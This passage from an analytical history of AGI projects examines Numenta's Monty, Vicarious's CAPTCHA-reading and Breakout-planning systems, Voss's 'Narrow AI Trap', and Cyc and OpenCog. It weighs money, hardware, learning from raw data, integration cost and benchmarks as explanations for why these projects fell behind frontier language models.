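Numenta turned the anomaly detector into a commercial product that monitored share prices, trading volumes and Twitter activity. In February 2016, it flagged unusual Twitter activity related to a company before the market opened, and that company's share price then fell sharply. This is only one success, and *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* doesn't report how often such alerts preceded a price change. Lavin and Ahmad also mention uses in monitoring servers and tracking the movement of people or vehicles. Numenta is private, and there seems to be no public figure for what these products earned.

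Numenta later used sparsity to make ordinary neural networks run faster. Such a network spends most of its computation multiplying activity levels by weights, and the result is zero if either number is zero. If 90% of the activity levels and 90% of the weights are zero, only about 1% of the multiplications matter. The actual saving is usually smaller, because finding and skipping the zeros also takes time. In November 2024, Numenta, which had set out to replace conventional AI, had 20 employees and was promoting "performance enhancements in today's AI systems".

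Hawkins had meanwhile changed his theory of the cortex. By 2019, when the five years he had allowed himself in 2014 ran out, he was arguing for the thousand brains theory, which holds that each cortical column learns complete models of objects. As a fingertip moves over a mug, a column records what the finger feels at each position in a coordinate system attached to the mug. Thousands of columns do this at once, for different fingers and patches of the eye, and they vote on what the object is. Hawkins proposed that the cortex uses the same kind of coordinates for abstract subjects such as mathematics.

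The new theory kept the idea of one repeated circuit but gave movement a central role. It also relied much less on a tall hierarchy in which only the top levels recognise whole objects.

### Monty

The Thousand Brains Project, which began inside Numenta, is trying to build AI from this theory. In January 2025, Numenta (2025) announced that the project had become an independent non-profit led by Viviane Clay, with seven full-time employees. Hawkins became its research adviser and joined its board while staying on Numenta's, according to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor*. The Gates Foundation partly funds the project. The team named its open-source software Monty, after Mountcastle.

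Monty senses an object one small patch at a time, as if looking through a straw. For each object it has learned, it stores a set of points with their positions, surface directions and colours. During recognition it keeps a list of hypotheses, such as "this is the rim of the mug, and the mug is upside down". After each movement it checks what it senses against each hypothesis and adjusts the evidence for that hypothesis. If a fork and a spoon are both likely, it can calculate where their shapes differ most and move its sensor there next.

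In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) showed Monty 14 views of each of 77 simulated household objects, then tested whether it could name each object and work out its rotation.

| Condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| With sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
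| The same, with every object blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The result in the last row is the most impressive, because Monty had never seen the objects in the wrong colour and some of them are hard to tell apart by shape alone.

Monty also learned quickly. After one view of each object, it recognised about 50% of them from new angles, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer (a neural network for images) trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A transformer already trained on 14 million other images named objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at judging their rotation. When the researchers taught the objects one at a time, Monty remembered nearly all of them, while the transformer kept forgetting the earlier ones.

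Leadholm and colleagues calculate that training the pre-trained transformer took about 528 million times as much computation as training Monty. That figure includes all of the transformer's pre-training, which can be reused for many other tasks. The researchers also left out standard remedies, such as giving the transformer altered copies of its training images, and they taught it one object at a time, which is close to the worst case for gradient descent. They disclosed these choices and said they weren't trying to show that Monty was better than all other learning systems.

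Monty has an advantage largely because its designers built in three-dimensional space, the mathematics of rotation and a way to measure the curvature of a surface, so it needed to learn only the particular objects. The transformer had to learn how rotation works from about a thousand pictures. Explicit design saved a great deal of data because the designers knew exactly what structure the task had. It is much harder to say what structure to build in for understanding a contract or a joke.

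Monty is still limited, even with objects. Leadholm and colleagues tested it in simulation on one stationary object at a time, and left compound objects and moving parts for later. The computation it needs to recognise something grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, though they hope to reduce this by letting objects share parts. In December 2025, in the Thousand Brains Project's video *2025/12* (2025), Hawkins presented the project's goals for 2026, which were to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities.

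### Did the biology help?

Neuroscientists accept several of the findings Hawkins started from. Activity in the cortex is sparse, and the branches of a neuron can detect patterns on their own. Some neurons, called grid cells, track an animal's position. The claim that every column uses similar cells to model whole objects goes well beyond these findings. Hawkins and his colleagues have done much of the work on it, and there doesn't seem to be a consensus behind it. Researchers could test it by looking throughout the sensory cortex for cells that track a finger's position on an object rather than its position relative to the body.

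Monty's results can't settle whether the cortex works as Numenta's theory says, because Monty could work perfectly even if the cortex does something else. Leadholm and colleagues say they weren't aiming for biological realism in the details, and Monty does its geometry with ordinary matrices rather than simulated neurons.

Neuroscience also left many of the important engineering decisions open. It suggested how a neuron might recognise a pattern, but not how to combine many regions into a system that understands language or makes plans. Gradient descent can adjust an early stage so that a later one performs better, but HTM's local learning rule had no obvious way to do this. As with OpenCog, the published tests gave no sign that a larger system would gain more general abilities.

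Hawkins was arguably right that one learning method could handle many kinds of input. Engineers now use transformers for text, images and sound with fairly small changes to the design. But they chose the transformer because it performed well, and they didn't first have to work out how the cortex learns.

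## Vicarious, Adaptive AI and other venture-funded companies

Like Jeff Hawkins, other founders used private money to try to build a general mind. The table lists Numenta and the best-known companies with a similar aim.

| Company | Founded | Brain-inspired? | Design | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive AI, later Aigo | 2001 | No | Cognitive architecture based on psychology and the theory of knowledge | Sold call-centre software; returned to AGI in late 2024 |
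| Numenta | 2005 | Yes | One cortical circuit, copied many times | Turned to speeding up neural networks; a non-profit continues the research |
| Vicarious | 2010 | Yes | Structured models of objects, based on the visual cortex | Turned to robots; Alphabet bought it in 2022 |
| GoodAI | 2014 | No | Agents that learn skills gradually | Turned to memory for language-model agents |
| NNAISENSE | 2014 | No | Neural networks trained on data | Worked for industrial clients |
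| Verses | 2018 | Yes | Karl Friston's theory of how brains predict and act | Published results on small games |

Company records are fairly reliable about investments and acquisitions, but less so about the technology, because founders write most accounts of it and private companies rarely publish their failures.

### Vicarious and the 90% claim

Dileep George left Numenta in 2010 to found Vicarious with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. Their early backers included the venture firm Founders Fund and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who joined the board. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos invested later. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) puts the total investment at $250 million.

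Phoenix did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. He and George had registered Vicarious as a "flexible-purpose corporation", a type of California company that may put a social goal ahead of profit.

In October 2013, Vicarious (2013) announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs, with success rates of "up to 90%". Researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken once a program solves 1% of its examples. Vicarious described its result as passing the "first Turing test".

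Other researchers were sceptical, partly because Vicarious had released a video instead of a paper. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had already heard as many as 50 claims that it had been beaten. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, pointed out that other groups with impressive brain-inspired vision systems had published their results and used benchmarks that allowed comparison. George replied that publishing makes researchers "work toward the next paper" and think only a year ahead. Phoenix added that Vicarious didn't want to help spammers.

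Vicarious published a paper in *Science* four years later. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that a single model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. People solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science. A model reached 90% only when the researchers optimised it for one CAPTCHA style.

The earlier announcement was therefore true but flattering. The lower figures are more relevant to general intelligence, because people can read a new style without practising on it. They are also better than they look, because an answer counts only if every character is right. Solving 66.6% of eight-character CAPTCHAs would require reading about 95% of the individual characters correctly.

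### How a recursive cortical network reads a letter

The model, a recursive cortical network (RCN), represents how objects produce images, and it interprets an image by working out which objects could have produced it. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) explains that RCN models the outlines and surfaces of objects separately because the visual cortex also seems to process them in separate columns of cells.

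The outline model is a hierarchy. Its lowest level detects short pieces of edge, and higher levels combine them into larger parts and then whole letters. Each piece can shift slightly, which lets the network recognise a stretched or crooked A. Sideways connections between neighbouring pieces keep the line continuous. Without them, the pieces could shift independently and the A might break into unconnected strokes.

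The surface model divides the image into patches and assumes that neighbouring patches look alike unless an outline runs between them. A striped letter A and a grey one differ only in their surfaces, so the network doesn't have to learn the letter twice. People can similarly recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one.

The network reads a word by passing messages up and down the hierarchy. Edge fragments send up evidence for the letters they might belong to, and the candidate letters send back predictions about where other edges should be. Suppose the image shows "un" with the letters close together. Part of it looks like an "m", and the first upward pass may rate that reading as most likely. But an "m" would leave part of the image unexplained, whereas "u" and "n" together account for all of it, so the network lowers its estimate for "m" over several passes.

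Message passing isn't guaranteed to find the right answer because the network's connections form loops, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find even an approximately correct answer in such a network. George and his colleagues chose structures on which message passing worked well in practice. They also found that it worked better when they sent the messages in an order based on the timing of activity in the cortex.

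The same model can also separate overlapping objects, fill in hidden edges and draw new versions of a letter without extra training for each task. A conventional vision system typically uses a different network for each.

### Why it needed so little data

George reports in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* that RCN outperformed deep networks on a benchmark for reading text in real scenes, using 300 times less training data. Simanaitis (2017) quotes the *Science* paper's comparison with a deep-learning program that needed millions of labelled examples to read one style of CAPTCHA. According to Vicarious, deep networks trained on CAPTCHAs did badly when the spacing between letters changed slightly, while RCN still performed well.

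Like Monty, RCN had this advantage because its designers had built in so much structure, in this case about how objects look. George called this structure a "scaffold" that evolution had created over millions of years, according to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*.

George and colleagues accept that building more assumptions about the world into a system makes learning easier but reduces the number of problems it can solve. They argue that the brain is a good compromise, with assumptions that hold across most of the natural world. People recognise faces easily but struggle to remember QR codes, probably because QR codes lack the smooth outlines and surfaces that the human visual system is suited to. A deep network can learn to classify QR codes, which the researchers take as a sign that it lacks these human assumptions.

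This argument is sensible for vision but less convincing as a route to general intelligence. George and colleagues hoped to connect the two through common sense. If Sally hammers a nail into the floor, people know that the nail is vertical, and the researchers think people know this by picturing the scene. Most of the necessary knowledge would then be in the visual and motor systems. But language models trained only on text have since learned to answer many questions of this kind, so they don't seem to need an explicit visual model.

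### Breakout with the paddle moved

In 2017, Vicarious published a second system, this one for predicting events and planning. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested it on Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks.

A schema is a small rule about cause and effect. For example, a schema might predict a reward at the next step if the ball is touching a brick now. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, and the program predicts an event if at least one rule for it applies. The program learns its rules from play, one at a time. Each new rule must predict events that the earlier rules missed, without predicting any that didn't happen.

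To plan, the program picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards. For example, the ball has to hit a brick, so the paddle has to meet the ball, so the paddle has to move left. The program can plan this way in a version of the game it has never played, as long as the same rules of cause and effect apply.

The researchers compared the schema network with A3C, a deep reinforcement learner that learns which actions lead to high scores without learning a model of the game. They trained A3C on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout and the schema network on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. They then tested both on altered games without further training. The table gives the average scores.

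| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C with object information | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target that reappears in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The schema network scored 36.33 on standard Breakout, and raising the paddle or adding a wall hardly changed its score. In another experiment, some colours of brick gave a reward and others a penalty. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test all the rewarding bricks were on one side. The schema network aimed for that side and averaged 5.77 points, while A3C averaged 1.55 with object information and −3.80 without it.

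Kansky and colleagues made some effort to keep the comparison fair. They averaged the best two of A3C's five training runs, but all five of the schema network's. They also compared the schema network with progressive networks, which are designed to transfer what they learn. After the wall was added, the progressive networks needed much more training, while the schema network needed none.

But the schema network didn't have to interpret the screen, because the researchers gave it a list of objects, with labels for the parts of the bricks, paddle, ball and walls. A3C received similar information in one version of the test, which helped it in two of the four altered games. Finding the objects is a large part of the problem in most real situations, and the researchers left that to a separate vision system.

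The game also had no randomness. If hitting a brick gave a reward only nine times out of ten, the obvious rule would sometimes be wrong, and the program would reject it. Kansky and colleagues removed contradictory cases from the data before training, and planned to extend the method to less predictable worlds. They would need to do this before using it on a robot, because a gripper may pick up a box once and drop it the next time, even with the same instructions.

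### From letters to robots

In 2013, Vicarious expected commercial uses of RCN to be many years away. It eventually chose robotics. Vicarious' *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty* (2020) mentions a $50 million funding round involving the investor Vinod Khosla and calls the company "robotics-focused". By 2022, Vicarious was supplying robots as a service to automate tasks too varied for conventional industrial machines.

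Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Vicarious in April 2022. According to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*, Phoenix and a team of engineers and business staff went to Intrinsic, while George and a smaller team went to DeepMind. George describes this as separating the robotics business from the AGI research.

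The American Bazaar reported in 2026 that the companies had never disclosed the price, so it is unclear whether the investors got their $250 million back. The sale shows that Alphabet wanted the staff or the technology, but not which. Intrinsic has since moved into Google. In *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost AI*, Ticong, Ekpotu and Abdullahi (2026) expect it to work with DeepMind and Gemini there. The robotics half of Vicarious is now in the same company as the kind of large trained model that its founders wanted to improve on.

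### Voss and the Narrow AI Trap

Peter Voss has alternated between research and business for more than two decades. He founded Adaptive AI to develop his design and later sold versions of the technology through SmartAction, which automated customer service calls, and Aigo. In *The Secret is Out*, an undated appeal for a strategic partner, Voss says these commercial versions brought in more than $100 million in total revenue, but he doesn't say how much was profit.

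Voss says that a prototype performed impressively in several demonstrations around 2019. His team then adapted it for call centres, where customers needed reliable results quickly, and added many handwritten rules about language, logic and business. He calls this the "Narrow AI Trap" and says he stepped into it "with eyes wide open".

Voss and Jovanović (2023) explain the trap in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*. Suppose a caller wants to return a damaged lamp, and the system doesn't know the shop's refund rules. A programmer can code them in an afternoon. Teaching the system to learn such rules from a manual might take years, though it could then learn another company's rules too. With a customer waiting, the programmer will usually code the rules, which improves the product through the programmer's intelligence rather than the system's.

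They also blame the way researchers measure progress. Academics need publications and companies need impressive demonstrations, so both work on existing benchmarks. They argue that an early AGI would do very badly on these, much as a bright toddler would fail a law exam. They conclude that no project has yet had both the right theory and enough money.

The toddler comparison is reasonable, but it makes an early AGI hard to distinguish from a system that doesn't work. Voss needs to propose other tests that outsiders can run. One would be to give the system and a group of young children the same unfamiliar tasks, chosen by someone who has never worked with Voss.

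In late 2024 Voss returned to AGI. His team removed the handwritten rules from its commercial software and restored visual input. About half of the team's 12 members now write lessons and tests for the system. It doesn't use backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust the weights in a deep network. Voss claims that the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, with less than ten person-years of work and no spending on cloud computing.

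This would be a remarkable achievement, since three-year-olds can discuss a huge range of things they have never been taught about. Voss says that his team checks each stage with standard cognitive tests as well as its own, but he gives no scores. Voss, who was just as confident in 2006, estimates that about 50 more people could finish the job in 18 to 24 months and sees no fundamental problems left to solve.

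### GoodAI, NNAISENSE and Verses

GoodAI had less outside pressure than most of these companies because Marek Rosa started it with $10 million of his own money, earned from making video games. It set out to build agents that learn new skills on top of old ones. By 2024 it was working on long-term memory for agents based on language models.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the inventors of the LSTM, co-founded NNAISENSE in Switzerland. He also wanted to build general-purpose AI, but by training neural networks. Like companies that designed their systems by hand, NNAISENSE took on commercial projects in industry, including work with the carmaker Audi.

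Verses bases its systems on active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains act to make the world less surprising. In December 2023 it ran a full-page newspaper advertisement announcing that it had found a path to AGI. Its later program AXIOM learned simple arcade-style games in about 10,000 steps of play. Like the schema network, AXIOM gains much of its efficiency by assuming that the world consists of objects.

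### Patience or method?

Vicarious, Monty and AXIOM all learned small tasks from little data, and Vicarious and Numenta both moved into narrower products. Voss's companies also moved into narrower products, but he hasn't published a comparable experiment. Judging from the records, impatient investors seem to be at most part of the reason for the turn to products.

Vicarious's investors seem to have been fairly patient. Most of the $250 million came after the 2013 announcement, even though Phoenix had said that full AI was at least fifteen years away. The company's method had run into difficulty before the sale. In 2020, George and colleagues wrote that learning complex models of RCN's general type "remains a significant challenge". They thought AGI would need to combine such models with other tools, including gradient-based training. Investors may have privately pressed for products, and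 the robotics business may have taken people away from research. But the company could have resisted that pressure more easily if its method had kept improving with scale.

The need for revenue clearly mattered at Voss's companies, but his handwritten rules are also evidence about how well the method worked. If the prototype could have learned a call-centre job the way a new employee does, the team would have had much less reason to write the rules. Voss could fairly reply that it was too early to expect this of a prototype, though by 2019 he had been working on the design for nearly two decades.

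Goertzel wrote in May 2026 that George was leading an AGI programme at the Astera Institute, a research organisation, with more than $1 billion committed to it. Jed McCaleb, who co-founded Astera, confirms this in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) and says the money will be available over the coming decade. That is about $100 million a year, compared with the average of roughly $20 million a year that Vicarious raised before its sale.

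Goertzel presents George's move as a sign that researchers are losing faith in larger language models. McCaleb, more cautiously, expects scaling to keep producing remarkable results but thinks it unwise for nearly everyone to pursue the same approach. George will work alongside a neuroscience group led by Doris Tsao. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, George's colleague from Vicarious and DeepMind, will lead research on models that learn hidden causes at several levels and use them to plan. They are also hiring engineers experienced in large-scale machine learning, so the programme won't rely on hand-designed structure alone.

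Astera's *Neuro-AI* says its teams don't have to raise money, make a profit or publish. That removes most of the pressures Voss blames for the Narrow AI Trap. Astera plans to measure progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI systems, which should prevent the team from choosing only problems that suit its method. But such tasks may not stay unsolved for long. If larger language models master them first, George's team will have to find new ones or show that its systems can learn the same tasks from far less data.

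## Why none reached the frontier: the competing explanations

Founders of the dedicated AGI projects usually blame a shortage of money or suitable computers, or say the contest isn't over. Critics more often blame the designs, which they think couldn't learn enough from raw data or had too many parts to integrate. The field also lacked a shared test that might have forced people to drop bad ideas. These explanations could all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If money was the main problem, a well-funded hand-built design should have got much further than a poorly funded one.

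### Too little money

In 2020 Goertzel blamed OpenCog's slow progress on a lack of funding and guessed that $25 million of focused money might be enough. Similarly, according to Mahoney in the mailing-list thread *The future of AGI* (2019), Linas Vepstas compared AGI research to astronomy, in which anyone can use binoculars but important discoveries require something like the Hubble telescope.

Most of the projects were small. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 active projects, most of them small to medium-sized, which on its scale means up to about 30 full-time staff. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. DeepMind and OpenAI trained neural networks and went on to build frontier models. The other two simulated brains and produced no generally capable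 AI, so size alone wasn't enough. But this comparison is weak, because the brain projects were largely neuroscience.

Goertzel did once raise more than $25 million, when his organisation SingularityNET sold digital tokens for about $36 million in December 2017. He points out, fairly, that the buyers were paying for something different, a decentralised marketplace where AI programs could sell their services. But OpenCog probably benefited somewhat. In February 2019 Goertzel wrote in the same mailing-list thread that "a fair bit" of OpenCog's development, including work on scaling it up, was now happening within SingularityNET's AI team.

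Cyc is a better test, because Doug Lenat's team spent its money on one hand-built system for four decades. Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, puts the total at $200 million, 2,000 person-years and 30 million rules. In Liu's summary of the plan, quoted in the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025), Lenat's staff would type in enough common sense to "prime" a "knowledge pump", after which Cyc would learn by reading and running its own experiments.

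If Cyc had begun to automate its own knowledge entry, each person should have been able to add knowledge at a rapidly increasing rate. In the mid-1990s, Lenat's article *CYC* reported about a million handwritten axioms after a person-century of work, or 10,000 per person-year. Liu's totals imply an average of about 15,000 per person-year over the following 1,900 person-years. The rate seems to have risen severalfold after 2015, possibly because the staff were by then adding rules for particular customers. Even so, people were still doing most of the work Cyc was supposed to take over.

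Cyc did become useful. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the company Lucid used Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to explain why it had chosen each patient. But Lucid first had to add medical information to Cyc's knowledge base and build a new interface.

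Goertzel could object that Cyc is weak evidence about OpenCog, since he never wanted people to type in all of a mind's knowledge. Cyc's $200 million also works out at only about $5 million a year. Vicarious had more money per year and a system that learned, but it didn't reach the frontier either. A few hundred million dollars was not enough for these two quite different designs, but neither case shows what OpenCog would have done with the same amount.

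AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, is harder to reconcile with the view that the AGI projects fell short for lack of money. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it in five to six days on two video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. AlexNet's guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

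The price of the cards leaves out a lot, including decades of research on neural networks and the work of labelling more than a million training images. But AGI researchers could use the published research and the images too, so lack of money doesn't explain why they had no comparable result at the time. It explains much better why they couldn't compete later, once the leading laboratories were spending billions.

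### Hardware: bad luck or a bad fit?

OpenCog's leaders said it ran poorly on graphics processors, the chips that made deep learning practical. These chips contain many small units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. A neural network suits them because it mostly multiplies large tables of numbers in an order that programmers know in advance. When a program reasons by following links in the Atomspace, the next Atom it needs often depends on the contents of the current one and could be anywhere in memory, which leaves most of the chip's units idle.

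Some of the difference was luck with hardware. Engineers designed graphics processors for video games, which happen to need much the same arithmetic as neural networks. If games had needed fast searches through networks of facts, OpenCog might have had better chips to run on. Goertzel still complains that AGI developers have to repurpose infrastructure built for multiplying matrices, and he wants a computing system designed for AGI.

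However, symbolic AI had its own special hardware long before deep learning did. In the 1980s several companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, and Cyc ran on them. The hardware explanation also explains little about NARS, because Wang designed it to work with insufficient resources.

The history of Cyc's general theorem prover suggests that the difficulty lay partly in the design. The prover could in principle use any of Cyc's knowledge to answer any question, so Cyc ran it when faster methods failed. In a note in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), Lenat admits that the prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. His team looked further back and found that this had been happening for decades. They turned the prover off about ten years before the paper appeared, and the only effect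 was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Computers had become thousands of times faster over those decades, but this didn't help Cyc's theorem prover because it had far too many possibilities to search. Lenat and Marcus estimate that tens of billions of new conclusions follow from Cyc's knowledge in a single step, and trillions of trillions after a few more. The number of possible conclusions shows the same kind of growth in PLN, so a faster chip would have let OpenCog search only slightly deeper.

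Using its faster methods, Cyc can work out almost instantly on an ordinary laptop how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. Cyc was quick enough at many everyday inferences but still didn't become generally intelligent, which suggests that something other than speed was holding it back.

### Learning from raw data

Critics such as Mahoney argue that OpenCog had no effective way to learn from ordinary text. If this was the main problem for the other projects too, those that learned more from raw data should have got further.

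Cyc shows how slow it can be to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat and Marcus describe how its staff would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head was wet. The reader knows because horses have heads and barns don't. Before entering this, the staff would try to generalise it, perhaps to "animals have heads". They would also add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. A language model can pick up much of this from text without anyone listing it.

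Handwritten rules can sometimes be very efficient. Cyc had to distinguish a moose from a mouse, and there are around a hundred million such pairs among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. Its staff covered them all by importing the standard biological classification and adding one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other. But biologists had spent centuries building that classification, and nobody has a similar one for everything people know about embarrassment or kitchens.

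Several of the dedicated projects learned from raw data: Numenta's HTM from streams of readings, DeSTIN from patches of images and MC-AIXI-CTW from strings of bits. None of them came near the frontier, so learning from raw data can't be sufficient. The projects never showed that their systems would keep gaining more general abilities with more data and computing power. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that methods that keep improving in this way eventually outperform the alternatives.

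This more precise explanation fits the known cases well, but critics worked it out after seeing which method succeeded. It also doesn't explain why NNAISENSE, which trained neural networks from the start, didn't build a frontier model. The money explanation probably does, since NNAISENSE had far fewer resources than OpenAI or DeepMind.

### The cost of integration

A new module may have to work with every module already in the system, so integration work can grow roughly with the square of the number of modules. A shared store such as the Atomspace makes it easier for modules to exchange information, but it doesn't guarantee that one module's output will be useful to another.

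Goertzel acknowledges a related difficulty in his May 2026 post, where he writes that the "big intelligence payoff" of such a system comes only when all its parts work together effectively. He lists seven requirements, including lasting memory, reasoning, attention and a model of the self. If each had an independent 80% chance of working, the chance of all seven working would be about 21%. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, but an investor could easily wait years without learning whether the design was good.

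Cyc provides evidence on both sides. It had 20 specialised reasoning programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, and they seem to have worked together quite well. One works out in advance everything that contains each place, so it can confirm in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another recognises quadratic equations and applies the formula. Cyc effectively gives each problem to all of them, has the most efficient one make some progress, and repeats this until it finds an answer or runs out of time.

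The designer of the quadratic program didn't need to know anything about the location program, so the work of adding programs didn't grow with the number of pairs of programs. Keeping programs independent in this way is easier when they all do the same job of answering questions in logic than when they have to combine vision, language, learning and action, as OpenCog's modules did.

Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, tried larger teams, total output generally fell, which they attribute partly to poor coherence and longer chains of management. If the same was true of other projects, spending extra money on more staff would have helped less than their founders hoped.

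But integration can't be the general reason the projects fell behind. NARS has one logic, HTM has one repeated circuit, and MC-AIXI-CTW has one predictor and one planner. All three avoided most of OpenCog's integration problems and still didn't reach the frontier.

### No shared benchmark

In 2016, researchers had no good way to tell which cognitive architecture was best. Kotseruba and Tsotsos reviewed 84 architectures and more than 900 practical projects that used them. They note that the architectures are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions.

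It was often unclear whether a system's abilities came from its architecture or from what someone had added for one application. Rosie, an agent built with Soar, can perceive the world through physical sensors, but its programmers added that ability because Soar doesn't provide it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that publications often give too little detail to tell the two apart. A long list of successful applications may therefore be due mainly to the skill of the people using an architecture.

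The surveys of AGI projects suggest that researchers rarely abandoned a design because it had failed a test. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 2020. Most of this apparent growth came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched GitHub and Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of those were inactive, 57 were still active, and 15 new projects had appeared.

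Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active if it had any visible update within the past three years, such as a blog post, even if the update showed no progress. They describe their count as a lower bound, since they may have missed projects.

The number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15 over the same three years, mainly because their leaders left. Itamar Arel, who led DeSTIN, moved to other companies, and Stuart Shapiro, who led SNePS at the University at Buffalo, retired. For most of the others, the survey lists only "apparent inactivity". Some researchers may have privately decided that their designs didn't work, but no public result forced them to say so. In computer vision, by contrast, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by such a large margin that most researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

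The projects would have struggled to agree on a common test. Wang and Hutter mean different things by intelligence, and Voss thinks an early AGI would do badly on existing benchmarks. A test also wouldn't have shown anyone how to build a better system. Numenta created a benchmark for detecting anomalies, and other programs later outscored Numenta's own. The lack of a common benchmark helps explain why some projects continued for so long with so little to show, but it explains much less about why their methods didn't work better.

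### Is the contest over?

Goertzel's most hopeful explanation is that language models are only temporarily ahead. If so, larger models should bring smaller and smaller gains while designs like his begin to catch up. In May 2026 he argued that gains had already begun to flatten over the last two generations of models, claiming that ten times the training compute now brought only about twice the benchmark performance.

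Those figures wouldn't show a flattening curve even if they were right. If every tenfold increase doubles performance, a hundredfold increase multiplies it by four and a thousandfold increase by eight. Each doubling takes a large increase, but the ratio is constant. Goertzel would need to show that a tenfold increase used to achieve more. He also doesn't define "twofold". A model that scores 60% on a test can't double its score, though it could halve its errors.

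Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The table uses scores from its reports *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the last column is calculated from those scores.

| Model | Date | Score | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
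| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Four models chosen from a longer list can exaggerate a trend, and Epoch's own estimate is a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Either way, progress hasn't slowed. But the index measures progress over time, not per unit of computing power. Laboratories could be getting less from each extra chip and making up for it by buying far more chips or improving their training methods. Testing Goertzel's claim properly would require knowing how much computation went into each model, which the companies mostly keep secret.

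Two of his more specific complaints are easier to check. He wrote that reasoning over long horizons was improving slowly, but estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, don't show slow improvement. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

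Goertzel also wrote that the gains weren't the kind of generalisation that AGI researchers care about. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, is a reasonable test of this. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best frontier model scored about 0.5% in March 2026, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the standard conditions. Goertzel couldn't have known the September result when he wrote, but it counts against his claim. The result doesn't show that more computing power produced the gain, since OpenAI may also have changed how it trained the model.

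Even if returns to scaling do fall, OpenCog will catch up only if it improves as it grows.

### Separating money from method

The table sorts some of the cases by funding and by whether they relied mainly on designed structure or trained neural networks.

| | Little money | A lot of money |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly designed structure | OpenCog, NARS, LIDA | Cyc, Vicarious |
| Mainly trained networks | AlexNet, NNAISENSE | DeepMind, OpenAI |

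Only DeepMind and OpenAI built frontier general systems. Judging by Cyc and Vicarious, money alone probably would not have been enough for the others, and judging by NNAISENSE, the right general method does not seem to have been enough either. AlexNet won a narrow contest cheaply with a good method, but no project in the top row had a result that changed its field as AlexNet did.

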